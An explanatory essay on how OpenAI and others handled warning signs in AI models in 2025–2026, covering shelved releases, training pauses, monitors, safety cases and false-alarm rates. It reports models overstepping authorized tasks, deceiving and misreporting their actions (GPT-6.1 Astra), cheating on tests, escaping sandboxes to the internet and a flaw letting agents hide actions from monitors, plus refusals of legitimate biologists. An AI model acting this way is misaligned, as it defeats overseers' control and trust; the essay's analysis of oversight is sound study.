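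Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. AI Lab Watch's review, *ChatGPT Agent*, describes the agent's performance as similar to that of past models such as o3. If so, the rating may have reflected greater caution, or concern about the agent's new tools, more than much higher test scores.

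The agent refused requests that might have been meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and other systems flagged suspicious ones for experts to review. The agent probably also refused some biologists with legitimate questions. An OpenAI researcher said releasing the agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible," Fortune (2025) reported. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

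OpenAI then took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5 and described it in almost the same words. In cybersecurity, OpenAI later began planning as though each new model could reach High. Repeating a precaution protects against a danger that tests have missed, but it also reduces the urgency of finding out whether the danger is real. A temporary safeguard can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

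### GPT-6 Astra, August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it reached the conclusion.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent. These steps were milder than halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which the company's framework prescribes for a model confirmed as Critical.

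OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI made these changes partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so the warning about Astra doesn't account for all of the delays and extra computing.

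On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

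The confirmation came 25 days after the first announcement. If OpenAI had waited for it, staff could have kept using a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for more than three weeks. This is the only one of the three precautionary ratings the developer is known to have confirmed later.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, so most defenders also had to wait for them. The safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while tasks that other companies' software ran through OpenAI's service would stop.

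### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

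OpenAI made this decision because it objected to how the model behaved, not because of a capability threshold. The behavior was partly a side effect of an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI kept part of its investment because it planned to build later versions from the same underlying model. It could also try again after shelving the release, but it could not have undone any harm the release caused users.

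### Eleven days without frontier training

A week earlier, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model had reached the internet from a training run that was supposed to be offline. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Either OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts did not cover this one, or the team missed its deadline by about two hours.

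OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI has also built a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. This control addresses at least part of September's delay.

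On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

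### Developers judge their own evidence

A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer is weaker when the developer also judges the proof. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders can check very little of this. *ChatGPT Agent*, an analyst's review of the product, describes OpenAI's security standard as so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside."

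Tests of GPT-6 Astra show why outside evidence matters. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. On 1 September the company called Astra its "most aligned model to date."

Four weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra completed an unauthorized attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it knew the setting was simulated. OpenAI's tests and the institute's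 covered different situations, so both results could be right, but OpenAI's results alone would have given readers too favorable a picture of Astra.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that governments should make such decisions. Companies profit from having the best model, and a rival may exploit any delay. Laws now govern some of these companies' safety practices. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union, but says its own rules go further than the law in some respects. It can change those additional rules on its own.

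### A pledge that did not last

Many AI developers have promised to halt development if a model becomes dangerous before they can protect against the danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for doing so as a common feature of developers' safety policies.

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

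A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals continue, a company that takes fewer precautions may soon develop the same dangerous abilities anyway. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's approach.

But developers usually face close competition, so the exception could apply most of the time. A company can also easily believe that its rivals are close behind and less careful. NASA had no competitor for its shuttle flights, but schedule pressure still affected its judgment about foam.

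OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company in a competitive market can stop for days or weeks, but not that it would stop for a year. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework, this time to make it stricter. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until that work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

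### Dangers that are not on the list

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Many odd signs don't qualify because nobody has yet worked out how to measure them. The testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o had no threshold to cite. OpenAI also acknowledged that its existing tests had not captured the failures of the long-running model it paused in 2026.

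The company keeps a second list of dangers it is still learning to measure, such as a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests. This helps, but neither list can include a danger that no one has thought of.

A *safety case* can cover more than a threshold, which a developer uses to check whether a model has reached a listed danger. Anthropic has adopted the UK institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that companies in other hazardous industries have long used safety cases. The developer has to explain why the whole arrangement is safe, so an odd sign matters if it undermines any step of the explanation.

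Suppose a developer claims that a model can be trained safely because it cannot reach the internet. If the model gets online during a training run, that reason no longer holds, whatever the model intended. The developer must then fix the gap or show that another protection, such as monitoring, is enough by itself. OpenAI argued partly along these lines after its agents escaped in the tests of September 2026, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The finding is useful but limited, because a capable agent might manage a more difficult exploit.

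OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that frontier training should continue only with a safety case. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that these requirements slow releases. It also says the company's safety group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the project will review them.

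Requiring a safety argument does not ensure that the argument is good, as NASA's readiness review for STS-113 showed. Anthropic wants safety cases to be clear enough to check and, ideally, to give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Each case then needs a reviewer who is free to reject it.

### The case against acting early

Even when there is no danger, precautions block legitimate questions, interrupt work and delay useful products. Delaying a model like Astra also keeps defenders from using it to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Each false alarm may make the next warning less believable, and some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their models to attract attention.

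Jackson agrees that dramatic claims by AI executives have helped their companies look powerful, but says many people who work on AI sincerely fear it. He adds that investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so shelving a model is an odd way to advertise.

A partial release can reduce the drawbacks of delay. OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber features restricted, and Anthropic released Opus 4 with narrow filters. The harder objection is that if real dangers are rare, most alarms will be false even when the tests are good.

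### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a developer's monitors check 1,000 unusual events, of which 10 are dangerous, and raise an alarm for 90 percent of the dangerous events and 10 percent of the harmless ones. They would raise 9 real alarms and 99 false ones, so about 92 percent of the alarms would be false.

| Dangerous events per 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
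|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 99% |

In the middle row, an alarm has a 1 in 12 chance of being real. If responding would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than 12 times as bad as the downsides of responding. A severe cyberattack would easily justify a short pause, but many smaller problems would not justify stopping all training.

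If the developer stopped all frontier training for 11 days after each alarm, as OpenAI did in September, the 108 alarms would lead to 1,188 days of pauses, more than three years, to deal with nine dangers.

Now suppose it first pauses only the activity in question for an hour while someone reads the logs. This check clears 95 percent of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5 percent of the real ones, leaving about five false alarms and 8.6 real ones. Stopping all training for 11 days after each of these takes about 149 days, and the short pauses add 4.5 days. The total falls by almost nine-tenths, and most of the long pauses now respond to a real danger.

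But on average, the developer misses about half a danger more than before. The calculation also assumes that the check uses evidence the monitor did not have. If the reviewer only asks whether similar alarms were harmless in the past, they may dismiss real ones too, as happened with foam. Using an actual monitor's false alarm rate would change the result, but OpenAI did not give a rate when it warned of mistaken alerts in its posts of August and September 2026.

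Monitoring also uses computing power when there is no alarm. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so the total amount of computing behind that 20 percent is unknown. But once the monitors are running, a short pause after an alert does very little harm if the alarm is false, and it prevents the model from doing more damage while someone checks whether the alarm is real.
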